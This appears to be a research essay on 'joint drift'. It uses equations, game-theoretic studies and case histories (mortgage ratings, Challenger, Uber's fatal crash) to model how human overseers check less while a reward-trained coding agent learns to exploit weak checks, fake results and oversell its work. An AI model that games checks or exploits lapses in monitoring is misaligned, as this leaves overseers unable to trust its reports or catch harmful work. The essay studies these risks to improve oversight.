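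The closed cycle is also fragile, because small changes to the assumptions can eliminate it. Suppose each extra check is a little more burdensome than the last, for example because it takes the engineer away from more urgent work. Checking then becomes less attractive as it increases, which damps the swings until the checking and exploit rates settle at a stable balance. If the overseer instead learns each month's exploit rate a month late, each correction comes too late and the swings widen.

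Chance matters too when there are few people. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations with a finite number of citizens and inspectors, random variation eventually ends the cycle, and each group settles permanently on one behaviour. When inspectors are very scarce, the result depends on where crime starts. If it starts above the balance, all inspectors end up inspecting and crime dies out. If it starts below, inspectors find little crime and all of them stop inspecting, after which every citizen turns to crime. On this account, when overseers are very scarce, a reassuringly low exploit rate at the start is more dangerous than a high one.

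That result depends heavily on how the inspectors learn. They learn only by copying one another, so once they have all stopped inspecting, nobody is left to copy it from. A real engineer can start reading code again after one bad week. The smallest simulated groups had just two inspectors, and Ishikawa and Fontanari say chance has too much influence in groups that small for a clean explanation. They also find that very large penalties suppress crime after all, partly because their formula for the speed of copying makes inspectors change slowly when penalties are large. It isn't obvious that a harsher training penalty would slow changes in an engineer's habits in the same way.

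### An overseer who counts incidents

The overseer in the first version knows *x*, which no real overseer does. Suppose the engineer instead judges the need for checking by the number of incidents found. The team finds an exploit only if someone checks the change and the check works, so the harm that the engineer sees is *x* × *m* × *d* × *H*, and the second equation becomes

rate of change of *m* = *b* × *m*(1 − *m*) × [*x* × *m* × *d* × *H* − *k*].

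One extra factor of *m* moves the balance to *x* = *m* = 20% and makes it unstable. Exploits and honest work still earn the same at 20% checking, but the engineer now sees only a fifth of what full checking would show, so exploits have to reach 20% before the findings justify that much effort. If checking slips a little below 20%, the team finds fewer incidents, so checking looks less necessary and slips further. The sum of the eigenvalues (0.8*b*) and their product (0.064*ab*) are both positive, so any small departure from the balance grows.

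Checking recovers only when *x* × *m* × 25 > 1, where *x* is the share of changes that are exploits and *m* is the share of changes checked. At 8% checking, exploits would have to exceed 50% of all changes. Below 4%, even an agent that exploited every task would produce too few findings, so checking never recovers unless a signal reaches the overseer from outside.

Suppose an engineer who has been sitting at the first model's balance, with 4% exploits and 20% checking, switches to counting incidents. The findings now justify only a fifth of the cost of checking, so it starts to fall at once. What follows depends on *a*/*b*:

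| *a*/*b* | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Checking passes below 4% while the exploit rate is still under 5% |
| 10 | Checking passes below 4% when the exploit rate is about 10% |
| 50 | Checking turns back up at about 8%, once nearly half of all changes contain an exploit |

Fast training is safer in one way here, because exploits become common while the engineer is still checking. With slow training, checking falls past the point of no return before the agent has changed much, so nothing seems wrong. The recovery in the last row is only temporary. The engineer goes from checking very little to checking almost everything, which nearly eliminates exploits. With few left to find, the engineer checks less again, and this time checking falls below 4% before exploits return. A standard test, Dulac's criterion, rules out closed cycles in this version, and almost every starting point ends with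 no checking and nothing but exploits.

This model predicts a slide because less checking leads to still less checking. The slide isn't mutual reinforcement, since more exploits lead to more checking by raising the number of incidents found. If the exploit rate were held at 4%, checking would still fall to nothing, and if checking were held at 20%, exploits would stay where they were. By this test, the influence runs only from the overseer to the agent. Mutual reinforcement would require a further assumption, such as that each undetected exploit counts as a success and makes the overseer more confident.

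This example is only an illustration. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a real team, and an agent whose every output was an exploit would surely alarm somebody. With enough random checks, the earlier correction of dividing incidents by checks also removes the extra *m* and restores the first model.

### An automated checker that stopped checking

The overseer in these equations could also be another AI model, and in one experiment an AI overseer did stop checking. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model together. The solver wrote programs or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug in the program or let it pass. In their theoretical version of the game, the auditor's payoff rises when it catches an error and falls with each check and each false alarm. This game has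 a mixed equilibrium like the engineer's, but they note that the two players generally would not settle into it.

In a training run with one fixed set of rewards, the auditor let 99.7% of programs pass by the middle of training. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become so common that these rewards gave the auditor too little incentive to keep checking. A good record reduced checking, which is one half of joint drift, even though the auditor doesn't get bored or tired.

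The solver did not get worse when the auditor stopped working. Wrong programs made up about 62% of its outputs on held-out problems before training and about 60% at the end. One likely reason is that the experimenters also ran every program against real tests when they assigned rewards, so an error the auditor missed did not have to count as a success. The auditor stayed active under a simpler set of rewards, based only on whether each answer was right. Its collapse was therefore not inevitable, but with only one run for each set of rewards, it is hard to say how likely it was.

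For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending every answer that the auditor flags, and a random share of the rest, to a more reliable judge. They estimate the overall quality of the answers by weighting each judged answer by one over its chance of being judged. If the judge checks one in ten of the unflagged answers, each one it checks counts ten times. This is the same division that corrects the engineer's incident count, and it has the same weakness. When the random share is very small, a few answers carry very large weights, so the estimate varies widely from sample to sample.

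### Trust as reduced monitoring

In the models so far, people respond to how much effort checking takes and what it finds. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies people who check less because a partner has behaved well. It defines trust as reduced monitoring, so anyone can measure it by observing how often a person checks, without asking how the person feels.

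They model this as a repeated game in which two players either cooperate or cheat each round, and checking what the other really did lowers a player's payoff. A trusting player starts by checking every round and responding in kind. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the uncooperative ones by a set margin, the player cooperates without checking in most rounds. If an occasional check reveals cheating, the player goes back to checking every round and never trusts that partner again.

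In the main simulations, the margin was three and a trusting player checked a quarter of rounds. Three good rounds are very little evidence, because by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound, a partner who cheated 63% of the time would still pass three checks in a row one time in twenty. Perret and colleagues therefore included a strategy that cooperates until its partner trusts it, then cheats every time. A player who checks a quarter of rounds will be cheated about four times on average before noticing. A player who checks one round in 25 would be cheated about 25 times, if the game lasted that long.

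The simulated players tended to copy strategies that earned more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, adding the trusting and exploiting strategies together raised cooperation at every monitoring cost tested. Trust helped by reducing the earnings that players lost to checking. Without it, players who wanted to avoid being cheated had to check in every round, and many of them lost out to players who never checked.

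This goes against the idea that less checking always starts a slide. Here checking could not fall below 25%, and whoever found cheating reacted at once. When Perret and colleagues lowered that minimum to 4%, cooperation fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma but rose in games where cheating was less tempting.

The model fixes the trust threshold and the floor in advance, so it cannot show people checking less each year. In the model, every check also reveals the truth. If a check found cheating only half the time, a player who checked in a quarter of rounds would be cheated about eight times before noticing. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. That strategy is a fixed plan in the model, but a coding agent trained on reward might come to behave similarly without a plan.

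### Users who check and developers who cut corners

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition of trust to users of AI systems and the companies that make them. The second player in its model is a developer rather than an AI system. The developer decides whether to spend money on safety, and the model has no training process that could find an exploit. The results apply to joint drift only by analogy, with the developer representing whatever makes an AI system less reliable when nobody checks it.

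Developers are either safe or unsafe. Users follow one of five strategies:

- **Always adopt.** They use the system in every round and never check it.
- **Never adopt.** They stay away.
- **Tit-for-tat.** They start by using the system, check every round, and keep using it only if it was safe last time.
- **Trusting.** They begin with tit-for-tat, but after three safe rounds in a row they keep using the system and check only a quarter of the time.
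- **Distrusting.** They also begin with tit-for-tat, but after three unsafe rounds in a row they stay away and check only a quarter of the time.

Each pair plays ten rounds. In the main runs a safe system is worth 4 to its user in each round and an unsafe one costs its user 0.8. A developer earns 4 whenever someone uses its system, pays 0.5 for safety, and pays a penalty of 0.1 if it is unsafe. The averages for one round are:

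| User's strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | User 4, developer 3.5 | User −0.8, developer 3.9 |
| Never adopt | User 0, developer −0.5 | User 0, developer 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | User 4 minus the cost of checking, developer 3.5 | User −0.08 minus the cost of checking, developer 0.39 |

An unsafe developer earns 0.4 more than a safe one from a user who never checks, but 3.11 less from a user who checks, because that user leaves after one round. If everyone at least tries the system, safety is therefore more profitable when about one user in nine keeps checking, and the other eight get safe products without having to check. The arrangement is weak because each checker would do slightly better by not checking.

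Bashir and colleagues studied this game both in very large populations and in finite ones where chance plays a part. They varied the cost of checking, which the table gives in the same units as the benefit of 4:

| Cost of checking | Very large population | Finite population |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1 in the finite population) | Distrusting users become the most common, and developers soon all become safe | Trusting, distrusting and tit-for-tat users exist side by side |
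| 0.5 | Both sides cycle, and safety repeatedly breaks down and recovers | Trust-based strategies lose their advantage, and most users either always or never adopt, depending on the penalty |
| 1 | Users stop checking, developers turn unsafe, and users then abandon the systems | As at 0.5 |

A single model produces all three outcomes when only the burden of checking changes. At a burden of 0.5, the cycle resembles the engineer's. Users stop checking while developers behave safely, developers take advantage, and users start checking again. At 1, checking is too burdensome to resume in time. The unsafe period ends when users give up on the technology, which an engineer under pressure to ship may not be free to do.

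The good outcome at low cost may not last. Bashir and colleagues also found that the state in which everyone uses safe systems without checking survives small disturbances only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. In these runs the penalty was 0.1 and the cost of safety was 0.5, so safety depended on some users continuing to check. If checking costs anything, users who skip it do slightly better as long as developers keep their systems safe, so the number of checkers can slowly shrink.

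For joint drift, the most relevant outcome is a different stable state, in which systems are unsafe and everyone uses them anyway. It is stable when two conditions hold:

- An unsafe system still leaves its user better off than having no system.
- The penalty for being unsafe is lower than the cost of being safe.

Neither condition depends on the cost of checking. Once everyone is using unsafe systems that are still worth having, a user who checks learns only that the system is unsafe, and a tit-for-tat user who then stops using it loses the benefit as well. Lowering the cost of checking can help prevent this state but can't end it. A coding agent that sometimes fakes its results but still saves its company a lot of work would meet the first condition, particularly if most of the harm fell on customers.

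In another set of simulations, users and developers learned from their own results instead of copying others. Safe behaviour survived higher checking costs in this set, largely because learners sometimes try a strategy at random, so a few users keep checking. When the share of random choices rose from 1% to 10%, 56% of developers stayed safe even at a checking cost of 2. Faster learning made safe behaviour harder to sustain, because users discovered sooner that they could save money by not checking. At a checking cost of 1.5, every developer became unsafe and every user left.

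In these models, a user who checks the system always finds out whether it was safe. This leaves out the main difficulty in overseeing an agent that exploits gaps, which is that a check can miss unsafe behavior. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model incidents that are only partly visible, and they call for richer models of how people trust.

### Failures that show up on their own

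The result depends more on what the overseer can see than on any other assumption. The two versions of the engineer's model have the same agent, harm and costs, and differ only in what the overseer sees. The model cycles if the overseer sees the exploit rate, but collapses if the overseer sees only the incidents that checks happen to find.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a very similar result mathematically in an unrelated field. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* models software that uses records of past crime to decide where to send police. In the simplest case, the software sends one officer to one of two areas each day, and the chance of choosing an area depends on how many crimes the records show there. The officer can only discover crime in the area they visit. Suppose the chance of finding a crime on a visit is 10% in one area and 11% in the other. They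 proved that the software will eventually send the officer to the second area every time. The first area then has almost as much crime as before, but no new crimes from it enter the records.

An engineer who uses the locations of past problems to choose which kinds of code change to read could make the same mistake. If slightly more incidents turned up in database code than in interface code, the engineer could end up reading only database code. Ensign and colleagues assume that crime does not respond to policing, but a trained agent could respond to what the engineer reads. Its exploits would tend to grow in the code that nobody reads, so the result might well be worse.

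They also considered crimes that residents report, which enter the records wherever the officer is. These reports weaken the runaway effect but don't remove it. In proportion to its crime, the first area should get 47.6% of the visits. Their formula gives it none when the records contain only discovered crimes, about 38% when reports have a weight of 10%, and about 46% when reports and discovered crimes have equal weight.

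For the engineer, the equivalent of a report is a customer's complaint or a crash, which reaches the team whether or not anyone read the code. Suppose that a share *s* of undetected exploits is exposed this way, and that the engineer counts each as a harm of 50, the same as an exploit found by a check. When checking is near zero and the agent exploits every task, the engineer sees a harm of 50 × *s* per change. Checking recovers if this exceeds the cost of a check, which happens when *s* is above 2%, and permanent collapse is then impossible in the model.

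That is a low bar, and it is the best argument in these models against a steady slide. Many exploits, including the fake compiler, would easily clear it. But the signal restores checking only after exploits have become very common, and the balance remains unstable, so the model swings between neglect and alarm. The 2% must also hold for the exploits that remain after the developer has removed the obvious ones in response to earlier complaints. If customers would not notice any trace of those, *s* falls towards zero and the model returns to the slide.

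## Have supervisors and those they supervise drifted together in other fields?

The joint-drift hypothesis doesn't require the supervised party to be an AI system. Banks that sold mortgage bonds before 2008, NASA's shuttle engineers before the *Challenger* accident and an Uber test car in 2018 all had supervisors who let bad work or dangerous behaviour through. Each case ended in a disaster that the US government investigated, so the records are unusually detailed. Both sides contributed to all three failures, but only the banks clearly adapted to the weaknesses of the people checking them. The banks' case is also the only one with good evidence that each side influenced the other.

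### Banks that designed bonds to pass a known test

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans they had bought and sold bonds called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS). The borrowers' repayments funded the payments to bondholders. Banks divided each pool into slices called tranches. The bottom tranche took the first losses, so the top one could earn AAA, the highest credit rating, even if many of the loans were risky. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) did the same with a pool of existing bonds.

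Rating agencies acted as overseers by judging how safe each tranche was, although the bank chose the agency and paid its fee. The bank earned more from a deal with a larger AAA share, so it had good reason to look for the riskiest pool that would still pass the agency's model. A deal that passed but was much riskier than its rating was the equivalent of an exploit.

The models were weakest on bonds that default together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and investors in the top tranche lose money only if more than 30 default. The chance of that is less than one in 100 million if the defaults are independent, but 10% if the bonds all default together or not at all. According to Witt (2010), a former manager at the rating agency Moody's, the model it used for CDOs in 2000 assumed independent defaults. The model adjusted for similar assets through a "diversity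 score", which made sense when a CDO mixed credit card debt with aircraft leases, but by 2004 most CDOs held mainly mortgage bonds.

Moody's main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), did assume that mortgage bonds tended to default together, but it underestimated how strongly. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) reports that S&P set this tendency at 40 out of 100. The former head of S&P's CDO group later thought that 80 or 90 would have been about right.

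Banks built many CDOs using the rating agencies' own models, so a single modeling error could affect all of them. Mortgage bonds placed in CDOs later suffered much worse downgrades than bonds with the same rating outside them, as one would expect if banks had picked the riskiest bonds at each rating.

### Fifty deals for each lawyer

While banks were learning what would pass, the agencies had less and less time to look. From 2002 to 2006, the number of RMBS deals more than doubled at both agencies. CDO deals grew eightfold at Moody's and more than tenfold at S&P. One Moody's analyst gave the Senate subcommittee figures for the lawyers who reviewed CDOs:

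| | 1999 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in the group | 7 | About 12 |
| Deals rated | 40 to 60 | Over 600 |
| Deals for each lawyer | 6 to 9 | About 50 |

If each deal had one lawyer, that lawyer had about one week to work on it, down from between six and nine. The deals had also become more complicated. Staffing didn't lag this badly everywhere. *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*, a news article on an investigation by the US financial regulator, reports that staff numbers rose incrementally with RMBS business.

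The agencies could have afforded more people. Levin (2010) said in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* that the top three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. Yet Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its RMBS model between 2002 and 2006. Witt had to work on improving the CDO model on nights and weekends because rating deals took up the working week.

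Until December 2006, Moody's didn't use its model for residential mortgage-backed securities on subprime loans, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Analysts instead compared each new pool of loans with subprime pools they had already rated. A method like this can let standards slip without anyone deciding to lower them. If each pool is 2% riskier than the last, the 36th will be about twice as risky as the first, even though every comparison looks reasonable.

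However, Moody's standards did rise on paper. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, McDaniel, then its chief executive, defended the agency by pointing out that it had steadily raised its loss expectations, by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. This is a fair reply to the charge that Moody's simply stopped caring, but the loans got worse faster than its criteria got stricter. An overseer can therefore become a little stricter every year and still catch a smaller share of the problems.

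### Did the banks and the agencies push each other?

The rating agencies checked deals less thoroughly because the banks were producing more of them. The analyst who supplied the staffing figures described constant adjustments to the time available for each deal and to which issues were worth raising. Banks also tried to influence who reviewed their deals. Richard Michalek, a Moody's analyst who read documents closely, testified that several banks had asked for a different analyst.

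There is some evidence that lighter checking changed the banks in turn. In 2006 Michalek wrote that he feared Credit Suisse was "taking advantage of the 'light' review and the growing sense of 'precedent'". His colleagues had accepted some makeshift fixes "for this deal only", and the bank then asked for the same fixes on the next deal. A Morgan Stanley banker cited an earlier period of leniency at S&P when asking for another. An exception that an analyst granted to save a day could therefore become part of the standard for the next deal.

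The Senate subcommittee also thinks that accurate ratings might have discouraged investors and slowed the production of new deals. If so, there was a loop in which generous ratings made deals easier to sell, more deals left less time for each review, and hurried reviews produced more generous ratings. Figures and testimony support the second step. The first is a plausible guess about what investors would have done, and the third rests on a handful of emails and interviews.

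Rising house prices probably explain much of the rest. They encouraged banks to lend to riskier borrowers and kept defaults low, because people who couldn't pay could refinance or sell. The agencies' record therefore looked good for reasons unrelated to the quality of their checks. Rising fees also gave both sides a reason to keep going. Even without a feedback loop, these shared causes could have made the loans worse and the reviews shallower in the same years.

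Banks could also weaken the checking without changing any analyst's behaviour, by choosing between agencies. Suppose three agencies honestly estimate that a deal needs a loss cushion of 18%, 20% and 22%. A bank that always picks the lowest gets 18%, although no agency has relaxed its standards. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found suggestive evidence of this "ratings shopping". Tranches with a single rating, particularly one from S&P, were more likely to be downgraded later. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of this research, also titled *The Credit Rating Crisis*, reports that when S&P updated its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch for a downgrade, and 14 of those deals had ratings only from S&P. But most tranches had ratings from at least two agencies, so shopping can't explain the whole collapse.

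Sometimes the overseers themselves looked for ways to pass what they were reviewing. In April 2007, S&P analysts were working on a CDO called Vertical, which an S&P director expected to perform badly. One tranche was failing the model by a hundredth of a percentage point, and an analyst reported that a colleague had "tried a lot of ways to have the model passed". After another day they found a mistake that had made the test too harsh, and the tranche passed. The mistake may well have been real, but analysts who look for errors only when a deal fails will miss the errors that help deals pass. S&P rated three tranches AAA. The CDO was liquidated in 2008, and all nine tranches were eventually downgraded to the default rating.

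### Better models that left old ratings alone

In mid-2006, S&P began requiring 40% more protection against losses on new subprime residential mortgage-backed securities, and Moody's raised its requirement by about 30%. Neither agency ran its existing ratings through the improved models. Both told the Senate subcommittee that the loans' actual payment record was a better guide. Several S&P managers and analysts said instead in interviews that the company lacked the staff and that mass downgrades would have upset the market.

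The payment record was a poor guide because many of the loans were less than a year old and had never been through a fall in house prices. A coding agent's clean record is a similarly poor guide if its mistakes take a year to appear. A team that improves its tests but runs them only on new code has the same problem, because the code it approved earlier has passed only the weaker tests.

Some banks may have hurried to get deals in before S&P's revisions. A CDO trader mentioned a theory that the late June 2006 deals "were crammed with bad stuff" for this reason. This is market gossip, but it was written down at the time and apparently affected prices. It suggests that announcing a stricter check in advance can briefly worsen the behavior of those being supervised.

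Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010). Once borrowers defaulted in large numbers, the correction was sudden. Benmelech and Dlugosz count more than 2,000 downgrades of structured finance products in November 2007 alone. Five hundred tranches fell more than ten steps on the rating scale, and over 11,000 of the downgrades in the crisis were of securities that had been rated AAA.

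### Seal damage that became acceptable

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint between segments of one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints. Engineers had seen damage to the O-rings on earlier flights and had come to regard it as tolerable.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) called its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program", because hours of testimony had passed without anyone mentioning them. At headquarters, the Chief Engineer was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The order of events helps to show what caused what:

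| When | Safety supervision | Seals |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | The panel on crew safety stops working and merges into another | |
| Late 1982 | NASA declares the shuttle "operational" | NASA lists the booster joint as having no reliable backup seal |
| March 1983 | NASA stops requiring reports of flight safety problems and trends to the shuttle's programme managers | |
| Up to January 1984 | | One flight in the first nine has a damaged or leaking joint seal |
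| From January 1984 | Monthly problem reports don't reach the programme managers | More than half of flights have one |
| 1985 | The centre in charge of the boosters formally restricts launches but doesn't tell the programme managers | Damage to a seal in the rocket's nozzle is over twice the predicted maximum |

NASA cut back supervision before the run of damage began, so the damage can't have caused those cuts. According to the Commission, NASA made them because people expected "routine" flights to need less safety work. A few successful test flights had reassured them, as a short clean record might reassure an engineer. Flights then became more frequent while the number of safety staff at the booster centre fell.

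It is less clear that weaker supervision caused the damage. NASA stopped inspecting the O-rings at the launch site, and the Commission listed this among several changes that might have mattered. But the Commission thought the likely cause was a stricter leak test. Technicians had doubled the air pressure used to test the joints, which sometimes blew holes in the putty that shielded the seals from hot gas. The senior official responsible for shuttle flights heard that the higher pressure would reduce the damage, though by then all four nozzle joints tested at that pressure had eroded seals.

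Weaker supervision probably let the damage continue. The people who could have stopped the flights never saw the trend, and those who did grew used to it.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines it as the way production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture entrench departures from norms (here, safety rules) in an organisation. NASA's repeated repairs to the joint seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and each return with a damaged seal made the next damaged seal look more normal.

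In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) rejected the popular story that managers under pressure had knowingly overridden their engineers. If she is right, replacing the managers with more honest people would not have been enough to prevent the accident. She later made a similar argument about *Columbia*, which NASA lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it at launch. Days after that accident, the programme's manager held up a large piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan describes both accidents as gradual slides with long histories.

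Normalization differs from the undetected exploit because the engineers had found the damage but stopped treating it as a reason to reject. In AI oversight, the detection probability can therefore overstate how much protection checking gives. If an engineer finds half of an agent's exploits but accepts 40% of those because similar ones caused no trouble, the checks stop only 30% of exploits. A coding agent's habit of overselling its results seems likely to be normalized, since users see it often and can usually ignore it without consequences.

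The shuttle case supports one half of joint drift, the change in supervisors. Tolerating damage to the rubber seals made people more tolerant of it, but the engineers' attitudes had no effect on how fast the seals eroded. A model trained on approvals, by contrast, could produce more of whatever its reviewers had learned to accept.

### A car and an operator who each relied on the other

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake.

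The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second because Uber's engineers had suppressed sudden braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that, the system was designed to brake hard only if this could prevent the crash entirely. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently.

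The engineers relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone, had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

Uber had removed two other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also removed the second operator. Until autumn 2017, one operator had watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator with a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars.

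A second operator might have helped a lot. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away only about 12% of the time. The real benefit is hard to guess, because the second operator's main job was working on the laptop, but few people would stream a television show for a whole shift next to a colleague.

The car seems to have influenced its operator much more than she influenced it. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The braking delay might have added to operators' complacency by removing false alarms that would have reminded them that the system made mistakes, but this is conjecture.

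Nothing suggests that the system changed because operators were paying less attention. Engineers set the braking rules, and the car did not learn from reward that it could brake late without penalty. The engineers designed the system to rely on an attentive operator and did not revise it when attention became less likely. The decisions to delay braking and to halve the crew were made separately but combined in one car, much as separate decisions combined in Rasmussen's example of the capsized ferry.

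There is little evidence that the operator drifted. The NTSB analysed her glances only on the trip that ended in the crash, so she might have watched the road closely for months or used her phone from the first week. Streaming a show is also a deliberate choice, so "complacency" may understate what she did.

### Would anyone call it drift without the disaster?

Like Rasmussen's cases, these three come from investigators who worked backwards from a disaster to the decisions behind it. Those decisions may have looked sensible at the time, and they may be just as common in organisations that never have an accident.

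An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 similar organisations suffer a disaster, and 45 of those 50 had cut back on checking. Investigators would see reduced checking in 90% of disasters and might well call it the cause. But suppose 760 of the 950 organisations without a disaster had also cut back. The risk is then 5.6% for organisations that cut back and 2.6% for those that didn't. Cutting back would still be associated with about twice the risk, but about 94% of the organisations that did it would have avoided disaster.

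Records from before the disaster are a partial answer, and the best ones come from the rating agencies. Moody's staff raised concerns about their workload in a 2002 survey and again in 2005. An S&P director warned in 2005 that adjusting criteria to "get the deal" was putting the whole company at risk. Both agencies had also published warnings about the mortgage market. The Senate subcommittee could choose the most damning emails from a very large collection, so a joke that S&P would rate a deal even if cows had structured it proves little. The figures for deals and staff don't depend on which emails were chosen.

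The trend in NASA's seal data is less obvious without hindsight. The quality director at the booster centre told the Presidential Commission that once someone assembled the data properly, the trend "just jumps off the page". Suppose ten of the 25 flights had damaged seals, one in the first nine flights and nine in the remaining 16, where nine is the smallest number that is more than half. If damage occurred at random, a split this uneven would still happen about 3% of the time. That is real but not overwhelming evidence of a trend, and it is weaker still because the Commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results. The engineers had even less data when they had to decide.

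The nozzle seal is better evidence, because NASA had written down a prediction first. Engineers expected at most 0.070 inches of erosion on the main seal and 0.004 inches on the backup. After one flight in 1985, they measured 0.171 and 0.032 inches. They could see from these measurements, without an accident, that they had misunderstood the joint, and the centre restricted launches in response.

People also disagree about what the NASA records mean. *Power to Explore*, a history of the booster centre, criticises later writers for mostly reusing the Commission's evidence and adding analysis to confirm its account. Such works do not independently confirm the Commission's findings. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan describes how correcting her own mistakes exposed errors in the documentary record and led her to revise the standard account. She still found a slide, but one in which people followed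 their organisation's norms rather than broke them.

Before the crash, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber supervisors who reviewed video from inside the cars caught 18 operators using phones. Uber fired nine and retrained nine. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the count is weak evidence of how common phone use was or whether it was growing. Uber could have used the cameras to measure operators' attention every day.

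None of the three investigations compared its subject with a proper set of similar organisations that had no disaster. The closest comparison is within finance. *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) studied 3,912 tranches of deals that pooled company loans instead of mortgages. These deals were also among the fastest-growing parts of the market, and their investors relied just as heavily on ratings. The top tranches of these deals had far fewer losses in the crisis than those of mortgage deals. Rapid growth and dependence on ratings were therefore not enough to cause a collapse, and the mortgages themselves must have mattered a lot.

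### From bankers to trained agents

The ratings case applies best to AI because the banks did roughly what reward training does. They tried many designs against a known test and kept those that passed. This was enough to fill the market with deals that exploited the rating model's gaps, even if no banker intended fraud.

Banks took several years to move the market towards the riskiest deals that would pass, and agencies could in principle have hired and retrained staff in that time. Training could cause a similar shift in an AI model much faster. A model like Cursor's can change every few hours, which would give its overseers far less time to adapt.

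On the other hand, a bank had powers that an ordinary coding agent lacks. It paid the agency's fee, could take its business elsewhere and could ask for a difficult analyst to be replaced. Much of the pressure on the analysts came from these powers, whereas an engineer reviewing an agent's code doesn't normally depend on the agent for a salary. The closest equivalent is pressure from the people around the agent. A manager who wants faster releases can replace a strict reviewer, and a company choosing between automatic reviewers may prefer the one that raises the fewest objections.

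The shuttle and Uber cases are mainly evidence about people, who relaxed after a few successes, tolerated familiar damage and relied on a safeguard that somebody else had weakened. The cases can't show what happens when the supervised side learns, because the shuttle's seals and Uber's braking rules did not adapt to their overseers.

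## Has joint drift been observed in AI development and use?

Unlike a shuttle's rubber seals, a coding agent can learn from the people who check it, so AI companies are the obvious place to look for a system and its overseers changing in response to each other. Researchers have found that people get worse at catching a system's errors even when the system stays the same, and that weak checks can teach a model to exploit them. But these findings come from separate studies of different people and different models. Demonstrating joint drift would require tracking how often a model exploits the checks and how often people check its work in one setting over time, and showing that each rate changes in response to the other.

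The exploit rate is harder to measure, because a team normally learns it from its own checks. An outside auditor would have to examine a random sample of the agent's work with better tests than the team has, and withhold the results from the overseers and the training process until the study ends. Otherwise the audit would become another check and change the exploit rate.

### An experiment with four conditions

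Suppose a large company randomly assigns similar engineering teams to four groups. Two groups use an agent whose weights stay fixed. The other two each use an agent that the company keeps retraining on that group's approvals. In each pair, one group has to check 80% of the agent's changes, and the other chooses how many to check.

| | Fixed checking rate | Freely chosen checking rate |
|---|---|---|
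| Frozen agent | Neither rate should change much | Overseers can change |
| Retrained agent | The agent can change | Both can change |

If lighter checking increases exploits, the retrained agent's exploit rate should rise further where overseers choose how much to check. If changes in the agent reduce checking, overseers who are free to choose should cut back further with the retrained agent than with the frozen one. These invented results show what each reading predicts after six months, if every group starts with 2% exploits and 80% checking:

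| Reading | Exploit rate of the retrained agent (fixed checking / free checking) | Freely chosen checking rate (frozen agent / retrained agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause, such as longer tasks for everyone | 5% / 5% | 50% / 50% |
| Overseers influence the agent only | 3% / 6% | 50% / 50% |
| The agent influences overseers only | 3% / 3% | 50% / 35% |
| Mutual reinforcement | 3% / 8% | 50% / 30% |

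The company has to compare the two rates themselves. The number of undetected exploits would be misleading, because even two independent increases multiply.

Overseers might also check the retrained agent *more* than the frozen one because they notice its exploits. Each side would then influence the other, but the result would be a correction. The experiment would have to run long enough to show that correction, because in the engineer's model exploits rise and checking falls for part of every cycle.

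A team required to check 80% of changes can still read them faster and less attentively each month, so the experimenters would need to plant a few known flaws in every group's work and count how many the overseers catch. Retraining might also improve the agent, in which case its overseers would be right to check less. The audit would then find fewer exploits even as checking fell.

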